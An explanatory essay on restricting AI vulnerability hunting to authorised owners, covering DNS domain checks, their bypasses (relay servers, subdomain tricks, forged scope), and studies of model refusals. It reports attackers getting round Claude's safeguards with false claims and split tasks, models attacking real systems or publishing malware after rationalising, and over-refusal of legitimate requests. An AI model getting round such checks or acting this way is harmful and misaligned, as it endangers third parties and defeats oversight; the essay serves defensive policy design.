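# Restricting AI vulnerability hunting to authorised owners: domain checks, source-code screening and their limits

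## What problem are these access controls meant to solve?

AI models that write software can also find mistakes in it, and some of those mistakes let an outsider take over whatever the software runs. The provider is the company that runs a model and sees the requests made to it. It needs access controls, which are rules about which users may have the model look for such mistakes, and in whose software. These rules are hard to design because a system's defenders and attackers ask for the same help.

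Suppose a user pastes a few hundred lines of login code into an AI model and asks it to find the flaws. The code inserts the name and password a visitor types, without checking them, into a command for the site's database, and opens the account if the database finds a match. A visitor who types part of a database command into the name field can therefore change what the command does and get in without a password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability, in this case the text the visitor types or a program that types it.

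The same answer leads to a repair if the site's engineer sent the request, and to a break-in if a thief with a stolen copy of the code sent it. Security specialists call work that is useful for both defence and attack dual-use. The sender might also be a consultant whom the site's owner is paying to carry out a penetration test, which means attacking the site and reporting its weaknesses. The consultant may do nearly everything the thief does, but has authorisation, which is permission from someone entitled to give it, for a particular system and kind of test.

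A real case closely resembles the invented one. In the March 2026 podcast interview *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, from Security Cryptography Whatever, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described giving the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 a running copy of Ghost, an open-source publishing system similar to WordPress. The model was told to audit the code, with at most a suggestion of which file to read first. It found that a visitor with no account could insert text into a database query. Exploiting this was harder because the server never displayed the database's contents, and an attacker could see only which of two error codes came back. The model wrote a program that sent a long series of queries, treated the two codes as yes and no, and narrowed down the secret keys by halving the possibilities each time. This made it possible to create a new administrator account.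 Ghost's developers needed to know all of this, but the same information would help anyone planning to attack a Ghost site.

Some requests contribute more to an attack than others. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade four versions of one request about a private codebase. Asking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Asking for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common web weaknesses, contributes a little, because it gives someone who stole the code a place to start. If the user also wants an exploit for each flaw, the model does the main technical work. If it must then find and attack machines on the internet that run the code, it does nearly all the work. The login request belongs with the OWASP scan. This is awkward for a provider because the login request is also one of the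 most common requests from defenders.

### What the models can do

For a while, AI models were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave some comfort. Carlini said in March that Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in perhaps two of 500 attempts. A month later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 working exploits.

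OpenAI has used AI to find vulnerabilities in software that billions of people use. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An attacker could chain them to corrupt memory and break out of one of the compartments that V8 uses to contain damage. The model also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system's kernel that could let an attacker gain rights the system had withheld.

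AI models have become much better since spring at breaking into whole networks, which takes longer than finding one flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April, a model completed one for the first time, a small and weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. That range has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, and a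 setup error gave the model a head start.

The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The result therefore shows fairly well what the safeguards block, but it is a poor guide to what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Defenders benefit from the same skill. Carlini's colleagues sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 122 inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla accepted all of them as bugs and, as Carlini recalled, judged 22 serious enough for an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A provider that refused all such work would also turn away defenders such as Mozilla.

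### Why only some models can have checks

A provider can check requests and answers because the model runs on the provider's own computers. The provider can require users to prove something about themselves, pass the text through a classifier (a separate AI system that sorts requests or answers and can block them), keep a record, and close the account. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, points out that usually only whoever controls the server can do this kind of screening. The security researcher Alex Stamos told KQED in April that anyone who misuses a hosted model leaves logs that the police can obtain.

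An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Requests stay on the user's machine, so the publisher cannot inspect them and has no account to close. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that users can remove any safeguards the publisher trained into the model, and that nobody can recall a model once it is released.

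How much this weakens the case for checks depends on how far open-weight models trail. In July the institute estimated that the gap on offensive cyber tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later test fits that estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. So checks on hosted models delay anonymous attackers' access to a given level of skill by something like half a year, while the newest skills stay restricted. For some flaws the delay may be shorter. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, notes that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller, cheaper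 models that were already public.

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, most of them large vendors. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to let the makers of widely used software patch first. But they objected that fifty companies cannot replace specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems, whose software Anthropic's engineers do not know well, and that a private company was deciding whose infrastructure to defend first. A check that individual engineers could pass would partly address the first complaint but do little about the second, because the company would still write the rules.

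### Four questions a check may answer

A provider that wants to help the engineer and stop the thief can ask who the user is, what they control, what they are allowed to test, and what they intend to do. People often mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another.

Identity is the easiest thing to establish about a user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that commercial services can verify a person's identity for less than $2. The provider then has a name on record, which may deter some attackers. But an identity check doesn't show who owns the login code a user has pasted in, and an attacker can pass the check with a genuine passport.

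Control means being able to change the thing under test. The engineer can change the site's settings, but a thief who has only a copy of the code cannot. In *Proving to Fable I maintain the repo*, Philip O'Toole asks for this kind of check for open-source projects. O'Toole created and maintains the database rqlite, and Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to look for bugs in it. O'Toole suggests that the model issue a key for the maintainer to place in the project's files or on the maintainer's public profile, where only someone with edit rights could put it. A test of control would clear O'Toole and the engineer but not the consultant, who usually controls nothing that belongs to the client.

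The consultant does have permission, typically in a contract that names the systems and the kinds of attack the client allows. A model can read a contract but can't easily tell a real one from a forgery, so providers are tempted to infer permission from control. The security company Aikido's *Domain Verification* page openly treats proof that a customer owns a domain as proof of the right to have it attacked. This inference is usually sound, but it fails for an employee who has the password to a site's settings without the employer's permission to attack the site.

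A provider would most like to know a user's intent, but the user's own account of it is nearly worthless. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening remarks, and all three models refused one and carried out the other. In a project Carlini worked on, which found some 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, the researchers told Claude that it was playing in a hacking contest, partly so that it would not refuse. The researchers were Anthropic staff, but they used the version of Claude sold to the public, so an attacker could get past a refusal with the same kind of cover story.

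Wybitul and Linder's group agree that a user's stated purpose is poor evidence, but they draw opposite conclusions. Linder and colleagues would judge a request by its technical content: how much of an attack the answer would supply, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the work takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Wybitul argues that content can't settle grey-zone requests, because whether the same words are harmful depends on who sends them. Wybitul would refuse these requests by default and let users unlock them with credentials that are hard to fake.

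Wybitul seems to have the stronger argument about the login code. By the measures that Linder and colleagues propose, the request adds little to an attack and defenders make it constantly, so a policy based on content would presumably answer everyone, including the thief. They also acknowledge that an attacker can split a large job into small requests that each look innocent. Their approach has the advantage of not requiring credentials. Wybitul's approach ties real names to requests, which creates a risk of surveillance, and it could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates.

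*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied a version of the credentials idea to cybersecurity. It suggested blocking requests for working exploits from most users but allowing them from authenticated researchers. OpenAI now runs a verified-access programme along these lines, and Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic does too.

### Three proposals that start from the target

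Checking a user's identity and profession doesn't establish whether they are authorised to test a particular website or program. Three proposals are meant to address this by examining the target. They are circulating without a clear author.

Under the domain-record proposal, a user who wants the model to test a website must first place a code from the provider in the site's DNS records, the public entries that tell browsers where to find the site. This shows that the user controls the domain, but their permission to test the site still has to be inferred from that control, as Aikido does.

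A second suggestion is that models should refuse to look for vulnerabilities in public open-source code at all. Anyone can download such code, so having a copy is not evidence that a user controls it, whereas having a copy of private code is at least weak evidence.

The third would have owners register their code with the provider. The provider would store a code fingerprint, which is a short value or set of values computed from the code, and use it to recognise the code even after small changes. The provider would learn from a match whose permission the user needs, but not the answer to any of the four questions about the user. It could then refuse or ask for proof.

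Security-testing services such as Aikido and Amazon Web Services' Security Agent already use the domain check. No AI provider appears to use the blanket refusal or the fingerprint check.

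## How can a domain record show that a user may test a website?

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory a browser uses to find the numerical address of the machine that runs a site such as example.com. Whoever registered the name controls its entries, usually through a password-protected settings page. Anyone can read the entries, but only someone with access to the settings can change them.

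Most DNS entries direct traffic to machines, but a TXT record holds free text, so it is a convenient place to put proof. If a provider gives a user an unpredictable code and the code then appears in example.com's TXT records, either the user can edit those records or the user had help from someone who can.

### The check step by step

An AI provider could run this check when a user asks an agent, a model that runs programs and sends network traffic by itself, to look for ways into example.com. The provider creates a random code for that user and that domain. The user, or a colleague who manages the company's DNS, publishes the code as a TXT record. The provider looks up the record and, if the code matches, lets that user's agent test example.com until a set date. After that, the user has to prove control again.

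Certificate authorities already do nearly the same thing. They issue certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real example.com, so they need to know that an applicant isn't an impostor. Barnes (2019), in *RFC 8555*, sets out the standard procedure. The applicant's software creates an account with a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. The authority sends it a token with at least 128 bits of randomness. The software joins the token to a thumbprint of the public key, which is a short value computed from the key, and runs the result through a hash function called SHA-256. It then publishes the output under a special name within the domain:

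```
_acme-challenge.example.com   TXT   SHA-256( token + "." + thumbprint )
```

The authority knows the token and the public key, so it can compute the same value. It looks for TXT records at that name and approves the applicant if one matches. The applicant should then delete the record.

The token is random, with 2^128 possible values (about 3.4 × 10^38), so an attacker cannot keep requesting tokens until one happens to match text already in the victim's records. In *Domain Control Validation using DNS*, a draft of best practice for the internet's main standards body, Sahib, Huque and colleagues (2026) explain that the check works only if the token is in the records because the provider issued it. A fixed phrase such as "AI testing allowed" would fail, because it might have been added years ago for someone else's account.

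TXT records are public, but a copied value is useless to anyone else because it depends on the key of the account that requested it. Barnes describes an attack that could happen if the value did not depend on that key. Someone between the owner and the authority holds back the owner's request, sends the same request from their own account, and passes the resulting challenge to the owner, who publishes it in good faith. The authority then approves the attacker's account. An AI provider that sold access through resellers would need to prevent the same attack.

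Tricking a site owner is easier than defeating the protocol. Sahib and colleagues warn that a dishonest service can give a site owner another company's code and present it as the service's own. An attacker could offer a shop a free traffic report, ask it to publish an AI provider's code "to connect the site", and so get the provider's approval to attack it. Their remedy is to include the name of the company that issued the code in the record's name. It would make sense to include the purpose as well, because an administrator is more likely to question a record labelled as permission for a penetration test.

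Certificate authorities also repeat the lookup from several places. Networks on the internet announce which addresses they can reach, and an attacker who announces a false route can divert the authority's query to a machine that returns the expected code. *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree their rules, cites attackers who did this to obtain certificates and impersonate websites, in incidents involving the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer Bridge. False routes often affect only part of the internet, so a lookup from a distant place may still return the true record. The forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* require at least four remote lookup points, each at least 500 km from the others, and no more than one may return a different result. The minimum rises to five on December 15, 2026. An AI provider could probably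 manage with fewer, since an attacker able to hijack routes has easier ways round the check.

Approval has to expire because domains change hands and staff leave. Certificate authorities may currently reuse a completed domain check for 200 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces that to 10 days by March 2029, mainly because a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and those facts change over time. An AI provider could be stricter and check the domain before every test, but it should ask for a new code each time. Sahib and colleagues point out that an old code still in place doesn't show that the same person controls the domain, because a later owner could have copied it.

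The DNS team doesn't have to handle a request for each new code. *Challenge Types*, by the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt, describes how an owner can point the challenge name at a separate zone, where software can publish codes without being able to change the rest of the domain's records. Let's Encrypt also warns that a change often takes as much as an hour to reach every DNS server. That delay is tolerable for a planned test, but less so for an engineer dealing with a break-in.

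### Who asks for this proof now

The testing companies that require this proof accept it in different forms. Customers of Amazon's Security Agent can publish a TXT record, place a file with a code at a fixed path on the web server, or use a separate method for private networks, according to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*. Aikido also accepts a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias of another. Pensar's *Verifying Domains* asks for a TXT record, or a code on the web server if the customer can't edit the DNS. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* limits customers to superficial scans of a website until they have verified the domain.

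Beagle Security's *Help center* explains that the check is also needed because a test produces sensitive information about the site, which shouldn't reach the wrong person. In Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor explains that XBOW offers its AI penetration-testing product only in the cloud, which lets it require customers to prove that a target is theirs.

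These companies have an easier job than the provider of a general model because their customers name a target before any work starts. Someone using a coding assistant may mention a website partway through their work, or paste in code without mentioning any site. A domain check can't catch someone who pastes in stolen login code, because there is no domain to look up. A maintainer could place a similar verification code in a repository, but that would be a different check. Domain checks suit agents that attack live systems, where the provider can require users to name a target first.

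Some domain records that look like part of a security-testing check are for staff logins and have nothing to do with security testing. In May 2026, 17 of 39 domains belonging to AI laboratories, toolmakers and related organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Stripe, had a TXT record beginning "anthropic-domain-verification". Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* explains that a company that wants its staff to log in to Claude through its own login system must first show that it controls the domain in their email addresses. It does this by publishing a value that Anthropic supplies. An outsider who finds the record can tell that somebody with access to the company's DNS set out to verify the domain with Anthropic, but not that anyone there may use Claude to attack the company's servers.

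OpenAI runs a similar check for staff logins. Its customers have seven days to finish an attempt, and a completed verification never expires. Permanent verification would be a bad rule for penetration tests, since a company that sold its domain could keep its approval to attack the buyer's site. Both providers already have working software for issuing and checking codes, so they would mainly have to add a purpose, an expiry date and a link to the agent's permissions.

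### Where control and permission come apart

Many small websites share a server with other people's sites. A shop owner on such a server can publish a code in a TXT record and reasonably invite attacks on the shop's own pages. But the operating system belongs to the hosting company, and a test that overloads the server also takes down the other sites. The TXT record doesn't distinguish the shop's pages from the rest of the server.

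Proof by web file is weaker still. People other than a domain's owner or an authorised administrator can sometimes add such a file, although AWS reasons that they cannot. Barnes points out that if a web server lets ordinary users write to the folder in question, any of them can claim the server's whole hostname. An intruder who has already broken into the server could also pass the check, then have an agent look for a way further in.

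Other hosting companies give each customer a name under their own domain, such as anna.host.example. If customers may pick names that begin with an underscore, one of them could register the challenge name and publish a valid code for host.example. A provider that extended approval to subdomains would then expose every customer's site to attack. Sahib and colleagues recommend extra checks for such domains, many of which appear on a volunteer-run public list. They would refuse verification altogether for endings such as .co.uk, which a registry runs.

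Subdomains cause trouble at ordinary companies too. Once a customer has verified example.com with a TXT record or a web file, AWS allows tests of billing.example.com and every other subdomain. The CA/Browser Forum allows DNS proof to cover subdomains but forbids this for web files. The distinction is sensible because the DNS settings of example.com govern the names below it, while a file on one web server doesn't show who controls a billing system that may run elsewhere.

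Even DNS proof doesn't show that a company may test a subdomain run by a supplier. Suppose a company points help.example.com at the servers of a firm that sells customer-support software. The company controls the name, but the servers belong to the software firm, which hasn't agreed to the test. Under AWS's *Enable penetration test*, customers can list outside services, such as the login company Okta, that the agent may contact but not test. That list doesn't by itself protect a supplier behind the customer's own subdomain. A provider could approve only exact names, as OpenAI does for logins, but this would mean more work for companies with hundreds of subdomains.

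If the company stops using the support firm but leaves help.example.com pointing there, a stranger may be able to open an account with the firm, claim the name and publish a web file under it. The resulting approval is of limited use to an attacker, because it covers a page that they already run. The danger is much greater if the abandoned entry is the challenge name. Some companies point that name at an outside firm that answers challenges on their behalf, and a stranger who took over the destination could publish valid codes for the whole of example.com. Sahib and colleagues therefore require the outside firm to tie each destination to one customer.

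A hired consultant, by contrast, has a contract but no access to the client's DNS. AWS handles such cases manually. The tester opens a support case explaining the business need and why they are authorised. It would be quicker for the client to publish the consultant's code in its DNS. Because the code belongs to the consultant's account, the record would show that someone in control of the domain let this particular consultant in, which is closer to proof of permission than most domain checks provide. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for certificates now allow a lasting TXT record that names an account and can carry an end date. A client could use the same format to admit a consultant for a two-week test by publishing a single record.

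Devices often have no domain. A router or factory controller usually has a private address that thousands of unrelated networks also use. Certificate authorities are not allowed to issue certificates for private addresses because they cannot validate them. If a device has its own public address and can serve files, they can ask the applicant to serve a file from that address. AWS tests private systems after checking that the chosen name leads to a private address. Anyone can arrange that, so the protection comes from requiring customers to connect the agent to their own private network at AWS. These checks don't help an engineer with an infusion pump on a workbench, the kind of specialist Schneier and Lie had in mind. For such users, a provider would have to rely on identity and employment checks.

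### What the law asks

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to deliberately cause damage without authorisation by sending a program or command. The Act does not define "without authorization" and has no rule about domain records. A record that the right person published would be useful evidence of a company's consent, but a court could still ask whether that person had the power to consent, and to what. Pensar tells customers that verification authorises it to test but also, more safely, that verification is evidence of authorisation.

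The difference matters most for an employee who manages the company's DNS but has no authority to order an attack. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money did not exceed authorised access under the act. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to use that database. By that reasoning, an employee probably doesn't break this law by using a company-issued password to add a TXT record. But if an agent then breaks into payroll files that the company had closed to that employee, the record is a poor defence, because the job of editing DNS entries doesn't normally include the power to consent to a break-in.

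Certificate authorities check separately whether a person may act for an organisation. When an organisation applies for a certificate that will include its identity, the CA/Browser Forum requires the certificate authority to confirm the request through a channel it has reason to trust, such as the head office or the personnel department. The organisation can also specify in writing who may apply, and the certificate authority must then reject requests from anyone else. An AI provider could make similar checks before allowing attacks on live systems, where a mistaken approval could do more harm than wrongly allowing a login.

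A good-faith researcher may neither control a website nor have permission to test it. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. It guides only federal charging decisions and does not change the statute, so a state prosecutor may still bring charges under state law and a company may still sue.

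A domain check would turn this researcher away. That seems acceptable for live websites, because a decision not to prosecute is not the owner's consent, and the researcher can often study a private copy of the software. But the check would also turn away people who have permission. Many companies publish bug-bounty terms, which invite strangers to attack named systems and report what they find. Participants won't have access to the company's DNS, so a provider would need to read and verify those terms separately.

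### Written scope and limited traffic

The consultant's contract normally comes with a scope document that lists the permitted systems and methods, the dates and an emergency contact, and is signed by someone who can bind the client. A provider could require this document before an agent starts. Since a model can't reliably spot a forged contract, the provider's staff would have to confirm the document through a contact they had found themselves. This check takes time, which is a reason to reserve it for riskier tests and for systems without a domain.

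The client could publish a SHA-256 hash of the scope document in the DNS record, alongside the consultant's code. The provider would hash the file that the consultant uploads and compare the two values. Any alteration, such as an extra server on the list, would change the hash. A match would link the written limits to someone who controls the domain, although a person at the client would still have to confirm that the signatory had authority.

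Agents also need limits that don't depend on reading the document correctly. During a test, an agent follows links and tries passwords it has found on other machines, and it may misjudge whose system it has reached. If the provider or testing company runs the computer the agent works on, it can put a filter between that computer and the internet to block connections to anything except approved targets. The filter's rules could come from the two lists AWS keeps, one of domains to test and one of domains only to contact. However, a filter that only allows or blocks connections can't distinguish an ordinary login at Okta from an attack on it, which requires inspecting the requests themselves.

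The filter must check the requested hostname as well as the numerical address, because one address may serve thousands of websites. It can't rely on the hostname alone, because an attacker could register a cheap domain, publish the verification code and then point the verified domain at a victim's server. To counter this, a provider can ask for a second proof from the server itself, such as a file served from its address, and repeat the check whenever the address changes.

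A more careful attacker can get past that as well by renting a server that returns the required file and forwards all other traffic to the victim. The agent then appears to be testing a machine that its user has the right to test. Neither DNS lookups nor the traffic filter will reveal the relay. The remaining clue is in the responses, which might show, for instance, that a server registered to a private individual is running a hospital's patient portal. A user who runs the agent's tools on their own computer doesn't need the relay, because the provider sees the model's commands and the output it gets back but can't control where the traffic goes.

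## Can the model tell for itself whether a test is authorised?

A domain record doesn't show whether a verified server is forwarding an agent's attacks to a hospital, but the agent might notice, because it reads the pages that come back. A provider could perhaps skip formal proof and let the model decide whether a test is authorised, based on the request and what it finds at the target. This would help people whom a DNS check turns away, such as the engineer with an infusion pump, and honest users would have nothing to set up.

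### Names that mislead

The first thing a model learns about a target is its name, but the name does not show where the traffic will go. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to hack Wikipedia, and it refused. It agreed when the request gave a local address, which normally leads back to the user's own computer. Both responses look sensible, but either can be a mistake. If a developer is running a private copy of a site under its public name, a refusal blocks a harmless test. The model can also end up helping to attack somebody else's live website, because a local address can lead there.

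Jones and colleagues want an agent to examine the server's replies, its certificate and the content of its pages, work out what sort of system it has reached, and weigh that together with what the user said before deciding. This is much better evidence than a name. But it shows at most whose system the agent has reached. It doesn't distinguish a Wikipedia engineer from an intruder, because both would send the agent to the real Wikipedia.

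The researchers accept that an agent can't reliably verify permission, so they sort targets mainly by the harm an attack could do. Red targets are government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and an agent should always refuse to attack them. Green targets are obvious practice systems, such as the servers used in hacking contests, and an agent should always help. Everything else is yellow and depends on context. Most security work is yellow, and the framework gives the least guidance there. The red rule is clearer, but it also blocks legitimate testing, because an agent would refuse a hospital's own consultant as well as a thief. Formal proof of permission would be most worth the effort for red targets.

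### Eight models on realistic sites

To test how current models behave, Jones and colleagues built 20 challenges around planted web flaws and nine around real sites with no known flaw. All the sites belonged to the red class, including those of grid operators, an airport and a military health service.

In the easy setting, the researchers gave the agent a bare dummy page containing a flaw, either at a local address or under a real site's name. In the medium setting, they gave it the organisation's real website, into which they had inserted a flawed page styled to match. In the hard setting, they sent it to unaltered public websites and told it to look around and plan a test, but not to attack anything. Eight models, all from US companies, tried every challenge five times inside the same agent program, OpenAI's Codex.

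| Model | Refused dummy pages under real names | Refused realistic sites under real names | Judged the realistic site real, under its real name | Judged the realistic site real, at a local address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 2% |
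| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% | 2% |

Several models refused to test nearly every harmless dummy page but looked for vulnerabilities in a site that appeared to belong to a real power company. Six of the eight models refused to test the realistic sites at most 5% of the time.

The instructions changed along with the realism, so either or both could have made the models less cautious. The easy prompt told the agent to exploit any flaw as fully as possible. The medium prompt called the job a scoped security assessment and listed the permitted pages and the rules of engagement, partly to keep the agents away from the real site's own features. Jones and colleagues didn't try the dummy pages with the medium prompt, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the wording. They suspect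 a lot of it did. When they asked the models afterwards why they had gone ahead, the stated scope and rules were among the most common reasons given. But such explanations are unreliable. In the hard setting, 69% of them cited a defensive purpose that the prompt had never mentioned.

The last two columns of the table give cleaner evidence of how a site's name affects the model's judgement. The researchers stopped each run after the agent first looked at the site and asked the model whether the site was real or a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the real site 85% of the time under its own name and 2% of the time at a local address, although the website was the same, so looking at the site helped very little once the address had suggested an answer.

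The researchers wanted an agent to inspect the target, see that it was a live red-class system, and refuse. That happened in 18 of 800 medium runs, 13 of which were GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs, but in 49 of those refusals it had not inspected the target first.

Eighteen in 800 is a harsh score, because no prompt told the models that such sites were off limits, and a consultant whom the airport had really hired could have sent the same instructions. The figure shows that models don't follow the policy Jones and colleagues propose, but not that they misjudged permission in the other 782 cases. In the hard setting, six models never refused and GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time. Those results are even less alarming, because the task was to draw up a plan and submit it for approval, which is how an honest consultant would begin. The researchers reply that a person, or a less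 careful model, could carry the plan out.

The study covers only web flaws, not the internal networks where a break-in often does the most damage. The providers have since replaced most of the models.

### Recognising a real target and carrying on

Later evidence comes from unintended break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for these exercises, so only their own training could restrain the models.

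In one exercise the fictional target company shared its name with a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target, found the real company, and attacked it in four separate runs, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that in all four runs it eventually recognised the system as real, but this never made it stop, and twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

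In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it.

An unreleased research model did better, but it still scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, an application belonging to a third organisation. It then noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Newer models may well be better at recognising real targets, but Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three accidents.

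### What a claim of permission is worth

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models in November. It made three requests about each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software: explain a flaw, demonstrate it with a minimal example, and turn it into a working exploit. Security experts graded the demonstrations by how close each would bring someone to a usable attack. Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for a demonstration or an exploit. The same five also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that the researchers counted as safe.

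These refusals are weak evidence of the models' own judgement. Among the closed models, the provider's filters caused 99.5% of refusals by stopping the request or passing it to a weaker model. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals came immediately, before it could have inspected anything. The benchmark also used isolated copies of software, so it doesn't retest whether an agent can recognise a live site.

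The researchers tested whether a cover story changes how models respond by adding an opening statement to the request on 50 of the tasks. One version said the user was carrying out a penetration test for a client, with an agreed scope and written authorisation. Others mentioned coursework, a job on the software's security team, or a benchmark. Three of the five models barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra became more compliant. It correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without a story, but only between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, depending on the story. Claude Opus 5.5 became less compliant. It still refused every risky request, but its rate of helping with safe ones fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

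Older models could also be more likely to refuse a request that truthfully mentioned permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending live systems in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of permission, and 11.6% of the rest. The gap may have arisen because students mentioned permission mostly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. To check, the researchers removed the mention from refused requests, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could come from asking again, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

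A user's claim to have permission should make a model neither much more trusting nor much more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to attack a live website, and ten of them are criminals. If 600 of the 990 honest users and nine of the ten criminals say they have permission, criminals make up about 1.5% of those claiming permission, compared with 1% of all users. The claim would be useful evidence only if it were harder for criminals to make than for honest users. Both can type it equally easily, whereas adding a record to the target's DNS is harder for criminals.

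### False claims in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used a false claim to get Claude Code to help attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to the Chinese state. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

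The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was doing defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that couldn't see the larger plan. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking around to breaking in.

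Better judgement about each request might not have helped much, because each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators' sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, eventually exposed them. A provider can detect such a pattern across many sessions, but one copy of a model working on one job cannot. Linder and colleagues cite this campaign to support their content-based approach, but dividing up the work can defeat that approach too.

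A domain check would have required a record published by each of the 30 organisations, and the operators had no such records. They might have tried to disguise the targets, but that takes more work than inventing an employer.

In another case, Claude questioned an attacker's false claim of authorisation but later helped with the attack. Claims Journal (2026) covers research by Gambit Security into attacks on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. The attacker told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty, then asked it to delete logs and command history. Claude reasonably objected that a genuine bounty hunter has no need to hide anything and has to document the work for the report. The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook instead, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks. An attacker who can keep trying learns which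 details raise suspicion. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* gives a later count of nine agencies, although some of the bodies that Gambit named said they had found no breach.

A true claim can still mislead a model about whether a test is authorised. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who boasted of collecting genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. A model that checked would have found that the bounty programmes were real.

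The account behind a request can also be misleading. The same review describes a political activist who spent a month running attacks with stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model on someone's account. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, so a good customer history would not have shown that a particular request was legitimate. A formal limit on each account's targets works better here. If a bakery's account may attack only the bakery's website, someone who steals its key can't use it to attack other sites.

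### Judgement inside a formal limit

It seems best for formal proof of authorisation to decide which systems an agent may attack, and for the model's judgement only to remove systems from that list. Attackers can supply most of the reassuring signs themselves, including a scope document, a job title and a local address. Signs of trouble are more often things attackers failed to hide, such as hospital pages coming back through a relay or an instruction to erase the logs.

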